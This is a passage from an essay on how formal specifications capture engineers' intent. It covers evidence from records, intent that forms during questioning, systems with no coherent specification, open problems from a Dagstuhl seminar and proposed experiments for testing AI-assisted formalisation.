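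The argument shows that text alone can't confirm intent, but it leaves open whether the user is the only other source of evidence and whether the user's intent is already complete.

### Evidence in records and existing systems

A project usually contains evidence of intent beyond the written requirement. Someone who asks for a bug fix normally wants the rest of the program to keep working as before, so Lahiri counts the existing code, tests and specifications as part of the intent behind a change. Brun and colleagues cite work that repairs programs using reference implementations, and work that generates tests from videos of people using mobile apps. At Dagstuhl, Yi Li described tools for smart contracts, which are programs that run on blockchains. Some of these tools infer rules from harmless past transactions, and others reuse rules from similar contracts.

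Such evidence can reveal things the user forgot or never knew. The Warsaw report, for example, is now a reason to ask about landings on one wheel. But past behaviour can also support a false assumption. A tool that had inferred rules from thousands of uneventful A320 landings would probably have found that both shock absorbers compress soon after first contact, and that rule would have looked well supported until the exception occurred.

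Records can also be wrong or out of date, as the errors in the train control document showed. When Dodds tells clients that a system behaves differently from its specification, some reply that the difference doesn't matter, and others that they changed the system six months ago. The mismatch shows where to ask a question, but a person has to say which version is right. Records therefore weaken the claim that only the user can provide evidence of intent, but somebody still has to confirm what was intended.

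### Intent that forms during the questions

Dodds also reports that when he works with clients to write a specification and asks whether it should allow a certain behaviour, a client may answer that they haven't thought about that situation. They may give the same answer when he asks about the consequences. In such cases the client does not yet have an intent for the model to match.

Defining intent as what an engineer would accept on reflection avoids part of this problem, because it covers cases the engineer has not yet considered. But it assumes that the engineer would reach the same conclusions whichever questions came first, which may be false. The engineer whose "within five steps" deadline was missing from every candidate may have thought of five steps only after seeing a late opening, and a different example might have led to a deadline of ten.

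Researchers could test this by giving engineers the same questions in different orders and comparing the resulting models. If the models match, the questions probably reveal an intent that the engineers already had or would have reached with any sensible order of questions. If they differ, each model partly records decisions the engineer made during the session. The model can still be useful, but the project team should record those decisions and the reasons for them, and a second engineer should review them.

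This makes the user more important, because the user is now deciding what the system should do as well as reporting it. It also gives more influence to the AI system that chooses the questions. If the formaliser asks only about ordinary cases, the engineer might never consider what the system should do in difficult ones.

### Systems with no specification to recover

Dodds goes further and argues that most systems have no coherent specification, even an unwritten one. They have many partial specifications that contradict each other, such as manuals, tests, customer preferences and the habits of the team. A client may offer a two-slide presentation as the specification of a giant system, or 7,000 pages of loosely structured text. The system may follow clear rules at its core, but outside that core, it is unclear what the system should do or whether its designers care.

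Dodds thinks formal specification works best for systems with simple mathematics, a clear boundary, broad agreement about what they should do, and rules that stay stable as the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, parsers and microkernels (the small central part of some operating systems) fit this description, but web browsers and word processors do not. He predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want." AI systems now write very large proofs, so we may soon learn whether he is right.

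Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* similarly argues that demanding a complete formal specification moves the burden of precision from the program to the specification, and that for a messy application the specification may be longer and harder to write than the program.

The argument is persuasive for browsers but weaker for an individual safety function. The A320's lock-out had a short, precise specification, and it failed because an assumption about the world was wrong. A pressure controller is also small enough for people to agree on what matters most. Dodds himself sees a future for partial specifications that, like test cases, are useful immediately. An engineer may never be able to specify a whole plant, but could still specify that the pressure must not stay above the limit for more than two seconds.

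### What the Dagstuhl seminar left unsolved

Researchers in software engineering and formal methods met at the Dagstuhl seminar to discuss how people write, check and maintain specifications, but they couldn't agree on what a specification is. Some reserved the word for descriptions of expected behaviour, while others thought nearly anything produced during software development, including code, could count. They decided to discuss the properties of specifications instead.

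The official list of open problems in Chechik and colleagues' report has only two entries: how to verify a language model such as ChatGPT, and how to find clearer terms for arguing about formal methods. The working groups raised several others that bear more directly on intent:

- The field has no shared definition of a high-quality specification.
- Validation methods exist, but courses rarely teach them, they are often specific to one domain, and many engineers undervalue modelling the domain.
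- Researchers lack standard tasks for measuring how usable specification languages and tools are.
- Nobody knows how best to choose between alternative specifications written by language models, or how to keep those alternatives from sharing the same bias.
- It is unclear how to combine specifications of parts into one for a whole system when the parts only approximately meet their own.

Validation can also take up much of the work. Zave told the seminar that 62% of the code in a large formal model of network architecture was there only to validate the model.

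A group that included Zave called it a bad idea for people who don't know a domain to model it with a language model's help, because they can't judge the answers, but a good idea for experts, who can use the language model to get started and to think of cases they had missed. By this standard, an engineer with no training in logic could still be the right person to check a formal model, if they know the system and the tool presents the model in terms they can judge.

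### Searching for requirements that nobody wrote

No established method seems to test directly for requirements that are missing from the text. A tool that marks untranslated sentences can find a requirement that the formaliser dropped, but it can't find one that nobody wrote down.

The closest results come from software with known bugs. Lahiri describes an experiment in which language models read descriptions of functions in large Java projects and wrote conditions that the results should satisfy. The conditions caught one in eight of the real bugs, including some missed by Daikon, an older tool that infers rules from program runs. Since a bug is a departure from what somebody wanted, this shows that AI-written conditions sometimes capture behaviour that developers care about. But the experiment included only bugs that somebody had already noticed, so it gives no estimate of how many requirements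 remain unknown.

The Dagstuhl group on domain modelling worked through a safety example in which a language model suggested edge cases and failures that experts might overlook. They did not measure how many it found or missed. Zave and Jackson's relation could make such a search more systematic, since a tool could drop one assumption at a time and check what would go wrong. But *the engineering roles of requirements and specification* criticises a later version of their framework for not explaining how to use it to help assure that a system is valid. The search also depends on R being right, because if nobody has required the valve to close again, dropping assumptions will not reveal the omission.

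### Evidence that a method reaches intent

Most of the experiments described so far scored a model against a reference formula or a set of tests that somebody had already written. A high score shows that a method recovers that reference. To show that it reaches the intent of a particular person, researchers could give the same incomplete requirement to several engineers who want different things:

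1. Each engineer privately judges a set of concrete cases that the text does not settle. The researchers hide these verdicts from the tool.
2. Each engineer uses the tool to produce a formal model.
3. The researchers compare each model with its owner's verdicts and with those of the other engineers.

If the models agree with their owners on 90% of the hidden cases and with the other engineers on 60%, the method has captured something that was not in the text. If both figures are 75%, it has probably recovered only what the text or common knowledge already suggested, even though 75% might look good on its own.

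The engineers should judge some of the cases again a few weeks later, because we can't expect a model to match their judgments more consistently than they match their own. Judging cases in advance might shape what the engineers want, so another group should see the cases only after using the tool.

This experiment would miss assumptions that all the engineers share. To test for these, researchers could take requirements written before a real accident and see whether engineers using the method identify the false assumption. The accident would have to be absent from the language model's training data, because a model that has read about Warsaw might suggest a landing on one wheel from memory. That suggestion would be weak evidence that the model can find false assumptions in other requirements.
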